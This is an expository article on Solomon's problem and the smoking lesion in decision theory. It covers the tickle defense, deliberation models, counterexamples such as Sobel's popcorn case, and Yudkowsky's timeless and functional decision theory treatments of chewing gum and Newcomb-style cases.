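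Neal answers with a story in which everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was a sign of future cancer but not a cause of it. They all wanted to smoke, but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained. Researchers later discovered that the correlation did exist, and a randomized trial confirmed that smoking didn't cause the cancer. Interviews found no difference between smokers' and non-smokers' beliefs or desires. The only explanation left is that a lesion affects both cancer and the rule people use to make decisions. There is no tickle to notice before the decision, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual one.

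Neal points out that Eells's argument works only if nobody makes a mistake about decision theory. Trying to be rational isn't enough, because philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be wrong despite careful thought. Neal also notes that Ahmed accepts a common cause of this kind when discussing the prisoner's dilemma.

Neal thinks one should smoke even in this version. If you noticed that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, you wouldn't try to protect yourself by deciding badly. An EDT advocate could reject the comparison, but would then have to explain why smoking is right when the lesion affects desires and wrong when it affects reasoning, even though not smoking protects nobody in either case.

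Ahmed's argument is still a good one for Solomon as Gibbard and Harper describe him. The kings in Solomon's books presumably didn't know that injustice was a sign of anything, so a preference for CDT over EDT can't explain why they acted unjustly. Neal's objection applies to a different case, in which every king has always known about the correlation. Benelliott's version doesn't need that assumption, because a king can habitually talk himself into things whether or not he has a view on decision theory.

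### Whether deliberation settles

Brian Skyrms raised a problem that remains even if all of Eells's assumptions are true. In his model, as Huttegger describes it, the agent's probability of choosing an act rises while that act has the higher V and falls while it has the lower. Following Eells and Jeffrey, Skyrms assumed that the correlation between act and state disappears as the agent becomes certain of what he will do.

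As an illustration, let the gap be 2.4x(1 − x), where x is Solomon's probability of sending. The gap is 0.6 when he is evenly undecided and 0 when he is certain either way. Starting from x = 0.5, abstaining looks better, so x falls. At about x = 0.055 the gap falls to 0.125 and the two acts tie. If x fell any further, sending would look better and x would rise again. Solomon therefore remains almost sure that he will abstain but can't settle on it. He ends up sending only if he starts out more than about 94.5 percent sure that he will. Skyrms wrote that the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

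Eells responded by adding pressure to decide, which would push the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that the result is a new theory, since an urge to decide isn't part of the preferences EDT uses.

Huttegger's own solution changes the other assumption. In this model the gap closes because the agent is learning about himself, and it keeps closing even while the two acts are tied. He has no reason to stop thinking at a tie if the act still seems to carry news, because more thought may uncover it. So when Solomon reaches the tie, he keeps reflecting, the gap drops below 0.125, and sending looks better from then on. Huttegger shows that in Newcomb's problem every starting point between the extremes leads to taking both boxes.

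This removes Skyrms's obstacle, but it assumes that reflection closes the gap. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for instance if the predictor knows something about how the chooser decides that the chooser can't discover. Such a chooser lacks what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what they do. Huttegger also notes that the gap needn't close completely, only far enough for the deliberation to reverse direction. That helps Solomon, whose threshold is 0.125, much more than it helps someone facing Newcomb's boxes.

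### Choices with no dominant act

Once Solomon's act is no longer evidence about his charisma, sending for the woman is better however charismatic he believes he is. Sobel showed that the tickle defense can fail in cases where neither act dominates, even if deliberation works just as Eells said.

In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, a man at the cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, and only then, the word POPCORN flashes on the screen too briefly for him to notice. He is suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby only if the signal makes him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Going might be worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, and staying −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. He might think popcorn 1 percent likely, but 99 percent likely given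 that he goes. U(go) is then −9.8 and U(stay) is −0.02, so he should stay according to CDT. V(go) is 9.8, so he should go according to EDT.

Deliberation makes this worse. Because going has the higher V, he expects to go, and that convinces him that there is popcorn. He ends up nearly sure of it whether he goes or stays. His act then gives him no further evidence about the popcorn, as Eells promised, but his reasoning still leads him to make a pointless trip. A defender of EDT might reasonably reply that going is no longer a sign of the signal if his calculations cause him to go, but this changes what Sobel's moviegoer believes about the causes of his own behavior. In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), Sobel argued that ideal followers of the two rules would also *hope* for different things in some cases where they have no act to choose.

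Jeffrey's revised rule doesn't solve the popcorn case either. He proposed choosing only ratifiable acts, those that would still look best on the assumption that one had finally decided on them. The rule works for Solomon, who thinks sending is better whichever act he has decided on, so only sending is ratifiable. Sobel argues that in the popcorn case only going is ratifiable. Jeffrey had lost confidence in the rule by 1983 because of a prisoner's dilemma that Bas van Fraassen suggested.

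Khan found a similar limit to Huttegger's model, using another example from Gibbard and Harper's paper. Death tells Tereza, who is in Damascus, that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death is good at predicting where she will be. Survival adds 10 to her utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Whichever city she leans toward, the other looks better under CDT, and in one deliberative version of CDT she settles on fleeing with probability 0.474. In Huttegger's model, if her two conditional probabilities approach each other by the shortest route, she usually becomes certain of one act or the other, depending on where she started. She would reach 0.474 only by a very particular path.

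### A counterexample with nothing to introspect

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer an argument against EDT that they think the tickle defense can't rebut. The title refers to Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". They agree with Lewis but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to support the charge, because people dispute the right answer and some theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to avoiding bad news.

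In their example, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture John or free him. He goes through two rounds, with a red or green light in each. Each light has a 90 percent chance of being red if he is to be tortured, and a 10 percent chance if he is to be freed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

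Paying can't change the coin toss. But if John is someone who pays, the red light in front of him might be one he rigged, so it is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein make one light bright and the other dim, in random order, to avoid a dispute about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If he never pays, the chance of a dim red light is 90 percent when torture is coming and 10 percent when it isn't, so his probability of torture is 0.9. If he always pays, those chances are 94.5 and 14.5 percent, so his probability of torture is about 0.867. He cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so under EDT he should pay.

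This looks worse for EDT than abstaining does in Solomon's case. People who pay see more red lights but suffer torture exactly as often as people who don't, so a defender of EDT can't point to better results, as one-boxers do. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defense fails because the news depends on what John actually chooses, and no feeling or belief he has beforehand can screen that off.

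The case requires some unusual beliefs. John's memory has gaps, and he is certain that he would choose the same way in both rounds. This certainty stops him from treating his present choice as an exception. But Isaacs and Levinstein say that the argument also works if he is less than certain, and that twins who choose identically can replace the memory loss. They concede that requiring John's choice to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's answer, but they are skeptical of that requirement because in some problems it rules out every act.

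## Solomon's problem in Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory", 2010 and after

People who follow EDT without the tickle defense take one box in Newcomb's problem and abstain in Solomon's. People who follow CDT, or EDT as Eells developed it, take both boxes and send for the woman. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), looked for a rule under which people would take one box and still send for the woman. He called it timeless decision theory (TDT), and Solomon's problem was one of its main tests.

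### Chewing gum instead of a king

Yudkowsky keeps the name "Solomon's Problem" because other writers already used it, but he changes the story. The original depends on a king's affairs having no effect on whether his subjects revolt, which nobody would say is true in real life. The smoking version has the same drawback, since smoking does cause lung cancer. Psychologists have found that people often judge a logical argument by whether its conclusion agrees with common sense, so Yudkowsky wanted a story about which his readers had no opinion.

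In his version, a study finds that 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10 percent of people who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers have a gene called CGTA, and gives separate death rates for people with and without it:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

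Gum protects both groups. In a laboratory test, saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria responsible for the abscesses. The researchers suggest that carriers of CGTA evolved a tendency to chew because they need the protection. The gene therefore causes both chewing and abscesses.

Solomon had to weigh a pleasure against his throne, whereas in Yudkowsky's example chewing gum reduces the risk of abscesses even though it is a sign of that risk. Anyone who avoids gum for fear of abscesses therefore makes them more likely.

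The overall rates in the first study are impossible, however. Whatever share of chewers have the gene, their death rate must be between 8 and 89 percent, so it can't be 90. The rate for non-chewers must be between 11 and 99 percent, so it can't be 10. This doesn't affect the argument, but calculating the verdicts requires some other assumptions. Suppose that half of all people have the gene, including 90 percent of chewers and 10 percent of non-chewers. Then

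P(death | chew) = (0.9 × 0.89) + (0.1 × 0.08) = 0.809

P(death | avoid) = (0.1 × 0.99) + (0.9 × 0.11) = 0.198

According to EDT, a person who cares only about surviving should avoid gum. CDT uses the same 50 percent probability of having the gene for both acts. The risk of death is then 48.5 percent with gum and 55 percent without, so the person should chew. If the probability of having the gene is p, gum reduces the risk by 3 + 7p percentage points, which is at least 3.

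### Why take one box but chew the gum?

Gibbard and Harper thought that Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem had the same structure, which would make it inconsistent to take one box and chew gum. Nozick had asked one-boxers to name a difference between such cases, and Yudkowsky offers one. Suppose you can make an unbreakable resolution to take only one box before the predictor examines you. Even CDT recommends making this resolution, because it would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. But CDT gives you no reason to resolve in advance to avoid gum, since that would not change your genes and you would lose the protection that gum gives.

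A two-boxer can accept this difference, because resolving early affects the prediction and choosing later doesn't. Yudkowsky replies that people who take one box get the same money no matter when they decided to, so a decision rule shouldn't recommend different choices at different times. Causal theorists reject this standard because they judge a decision by what it causes. Yudkowsky admits that the standard rests on a hidden assumption, which he takes up in the paper's next section.

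The argument also depends on what the predictor looks at. In the forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a predictor called Omega checks only whether the chooser's DNA contains a gene that most two-boxers have. Resolving to take one box can't change the chooser's genes, so by Yudkowsky's test this problem belongs with the chewing-gum problem, even though it has the two boxes and the million dollars of Newcomb's problem.

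Yudkowsky argues against evidential decision theory with a case called Newcomb's Soda. In a clinical trial, a computer randomly gives each subject one of two sodas. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Each subject then chooses an ice cream. Subjects who drank the soda that produces a desire for chocolate will receive $1,000,000, and those who eat vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among previous subjects, 90 percent of those who chose each flavor had drunk the soda that produces a desire for it.

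At the time of choice, EDT values eating chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, the same as one-boxing and two-boxing with a 90 percent accurate predictor. But a resolution made before drinking is no evidence about which soda the computer will pick, so resolving to eat vanilla is worth $501,000 and resolving to eat chocolate $500,000. EDT therefore recommends resolving beforehand to eat vanilla, but eating chocolate if you have made no resolution.

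Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is tiny, but it shows that some people naturally give this pair of answers. The result also counts against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people combine evidential and causal utilities, and take one box because a million dollars outweighs a thousand. The same sums are at stake in the soda problem, so if he were right, the three one-boxers should have chosen chocolate.

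EDT would give both of the answers Yudkowsky wants if the tickle defense were used for the gum and not for the boxes. But he complains that Eells developed the defense until it recommended taking both boxes as well, and he thinks using it only for the gum would need a justification, of the kind Ahmed later offered.

### Computations E and X

TDT treats a decision as the result of a computation. Yudkowsky explains the idea with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines but haven't worked out the answer, so you know only that they will display the same number. No signal passes between them, and even complete knowledge of how they started out doesn't screen off one display from the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds the answer to his causal diagram as a separate node, with arrows to both displays.

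If Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of your reasoning, its result determines both your choice and the prediction. Under TDT, you should choose as if you were setting that result everywhere the computation runs, so you should take one box.

Nobody copies anyone's reasoning in the gum case, and Yudkowsky first asks how such a case could arise. If everyone followed CDT, or EDT with the tickle defense, they would all start chewing once they read the research, and chewing would no longer be evidence of having the gene. For the correlation to survive, the gene must affect what people decide even when they know the statistics.

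Yudkowsky invents a deliberately silly history to make this possible. Humans evolved to follow EDT without the tickle defense. About 50,000 years ago, the first statisticians drew tables of medical outcomes on cave walls, and people gave up gum to convince themselves that they didn't have the gene. This harmed the carriers so much that a mutation spread which made only carriers decide differently. People without the gene now run a computation called E, which returns "avoid gum", while people with the gene run one called X, which returns "chew gum".

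So the gene affects people's throats and determines which computation they run, but it doesn't affect what either computation returns. The result of a computation also doesn't affect who has the gene. If X had returned "avoid gum", the same people would have had the gene, and more of them would have died. Everyone would have avoided gum, so avoiding it wouldn't have been evidence about anyone's genes.

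One person in the story, Louie, has to decide whether to chew. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he has the gene. Applying the three rules to the mortality table gives these risks of death:

| | Chews gum | Avoids gum |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 89% | 11% |
| CDT | 48.5% | 55% |
| TDT | 50% | 55% |

Under EDT, chewing is proof that Louie has the gene, because only carriers chew. CDT varies his act and keeps the gene's probability at 50 percent. TDT varies the output of X. If Louie has the gene, he runs X, and his risk is 89 percent if X returns chewing and 99 percent if it doesn't. If he lacks the gene, he runs E and avoids gum whatever X returns, so his risk stays at 11 percent. TDT therefore recommends chewing, as CDT does, but by a slightly smaller margin.

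Yudkowsky thinks this also shows what is wrong with avoiding gum. A carrier who thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that X returns a different answer for them than for everyone else who runs it, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 has a different answer in Mongolia.

He also proposes a test. Suppose the abscesses are merely uncomfortable. A non-carrier who follows EDT expects many abscesses if they chew gum, but would find very few if they tried it for a few months. An evidential theorist could answer that chewing gum as an experiment isn't the kind of chewing the gene causes, so EDT would have predicted the low rate too.

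TDT's verdict requires only that the result of a person's decision has no influence on their genes, so it would be the same without the cave paintings, if the gene simply made people crave gum. Yudkowsky needs the invented history to preserve the correlation that makes EDT give the wrong answer. But the example is weak, because if Louie knows that he runs X, he knows that he has the gene, and EDT then also recommends chewing, since a risk of 89 percent is better than 99 percent. The example is a problem for EDT only if Louie understands both ways of deciding but can't tell which one he is using.

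### A defense of chocolate ice cream

The 2013 forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues that a theory like TDT should sometimes recommend avoiding gum, depending on what the people in the study knew. If they had never heard of a link between gum and the gene, none of them avoided gum to get good news about their genes. A reader who avoids it for that reason learns nothing from doing so, and might as well chew. But if the people in the study knew everything the reader knows, some of them presumably reasoned as the reader does, and the correlation held anyway. In that case, the post says, the reader should avoid gum.

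The distinction is useful, but it only shows when an act is evidence. The post's argument for acting on that evidence is based on winnings. It describes a version of Newcomb's Soda in which the ice cream matches the soda 999,999 times in a million. By its calculation, over a million rounds someone who always ate chocolate would win about $1 trillion, and someone who always ate vanilla would win about $1 billion.

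These totals assume that the soda would still match the ice cream for a player who always chose the same flavor. But the computer assigns the sodas at random, half of each. A player who ate vanilla every time would get the chocolate soda in about 500,000 rounds and win about $501 billion, compared with about $500 billion for a player who always ate chocolate.

The post's answer to the precommitment argument has the same weakness. If all the earlier subjects made binding resolutions before drinking, and 90 percent still got the matching soda, then EDT recommends resolving to eat chocolate, so it gives the same advice before and after the soda. But if the computer picks sodas at random, nothing could make them match resolutions people have already made. A subject who heard of such a record should suspect luck, or doubt that the computer was picking at random.

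The post also rejects the tickle defense, because the gene in the problem makes people *choose* gum, not want it. One commenter replied that if many subjects had followed CDT or EDT, their choices wouldn't have depended on the soda, and there would have been no correlation. The poster answered that the soda might affect which theory people find convincing. Such a soda would be much like Yudkowsky's E and X and the lesion Neal later described, but Yudkowsky and Neal both conclude that one should ignore the bad news.

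*Did EDT get it right all along?*, another forum post, also defends the evidential choice in medical cases, though it acknowledges that most people on the forum seemed to disagree. It argues from a new thought experiment, similar in structure to the smoking case, in which its author thinks people should take one box. Opponents can reply that if the structure is the same and one should clearly smoke, one should take both boxes in the new case too.

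### Functional decision theory and the smoking lesion

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares presented a successor to TDT called functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, people should ask which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They repeat the precommitment argument, but use the smoking example that Yudkowsky had avoided in 2010.

In this version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99 percent chance of fatal cancer. Everyone else has a 1 percent chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Fiona, who follows FDT, doesn't know whether she has the lesion. The lesion changes what people like, so she might be running either of two decision functions, one for people who love smoking and one for people who mildly dislike it.

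Suppose Fiona has the lesion with probability p. If the function for people who love smoking returns "smoke" instead of "refrain", she gains $1,000 if she has the lesion and nothing if she doesn't, and her risk of cancer stays the same. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000. Louie's calculation has the same form. Chewing gum reduces a carrier's risk by 10 points, and Louie has a 50 percent chance of being a carrier, so TDT favors chewing by 5 points.

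Fiona has to make this calculation without knowing whether she likes smoking. Eells had objected that such cases are contrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that the case is unfair to EDT, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. A follower of EDT must therefore live among people who make decisions differently, and not know it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. *Smoking Lesion*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, also calls it "needlessly confusing".

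They prefer an example in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and writes a letter asking her for $1,000, but sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. If she gets the letter and pays, her house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying however well she knows her own mind. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. People who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse, but they get the letter only when their houses are free of termites.

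*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, presented functional decision theory and gave new counterexamples to both evidential and causal decision theory.

### Why the prediction would change but the gene wouldn't

TDT and FDT recommend taking one box and chewing gum because they assume that a prediction depends on the chooser's reasoning in a way that a gene doesn't. *Counterfactuals*, a forum post, points out that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, just as a person's brain causes both their choice and the prediction. It asks why, then, we should imagine a different prediction when we imagine a different choice, but keep the lesion the same. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor has an accurate model of the person's reasoning, and the lesion doesn't. They concede that nobody has a general method for working out what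 depends on a decision in this sense.

Their answer is convincing if the predictor runs a copy of the chooser's reasoning, but less convincing if the predictor relies on rougher clues. In 2010 Yudkowsky handled imperfect predictions by drawing an arrow from the chooser's computation to the prediction, which he admitted was "somewhat ad-hoc".

The two-boxing gene example shows how hard it can be to decide where the arrows go. If Omega rewards people for having a particular piece of DNA, their reasoning can't affect whether they have it, and TDT should recommend taking both boxes. But suppose Omega rewards whichever gene a study has linked to taking one box, and the people in the study reasoned as the chooser does. If that reasoning had led to a different choice, the study might have singled out a different gene, and Omega might have rewarded different people.

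Neal argues that CDT can handle these cases without any new kind of dependence. With today's methods, a predictor could do moderately well from statistical patterns in facts such as people's ages and grades. Neal thinks one should take both boxes from such a predictor, which makes the problem like the gum case. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. If anything that functions like a mind is conscious, the simulation would be conscious too, and choosers couldn't tell whether they were the simulation or the real person.

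Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and you care about how much the real person gets. Taking one box causes the real person to get $1,000,000 more if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you are the real person. CDT therefore favors taking one box by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. A follower of CDT could take one box from this predictor and still chew gum, the combination that Yudkowsky had designed TDT to recommend.

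Yudkowsky and Neal still disagree about whether a predictor could be almost always right without simulating anyone. Yudkowsky thinks so, because a fast computation can give the same answer as a slow one. For example, when the young Gauss was told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, he knew at once that the total was 5,050. Yudkowsky would take only one box if the predictor used shortcuts like this and was right 999 times in 1,000. Neal denies that such a predictor is possible.
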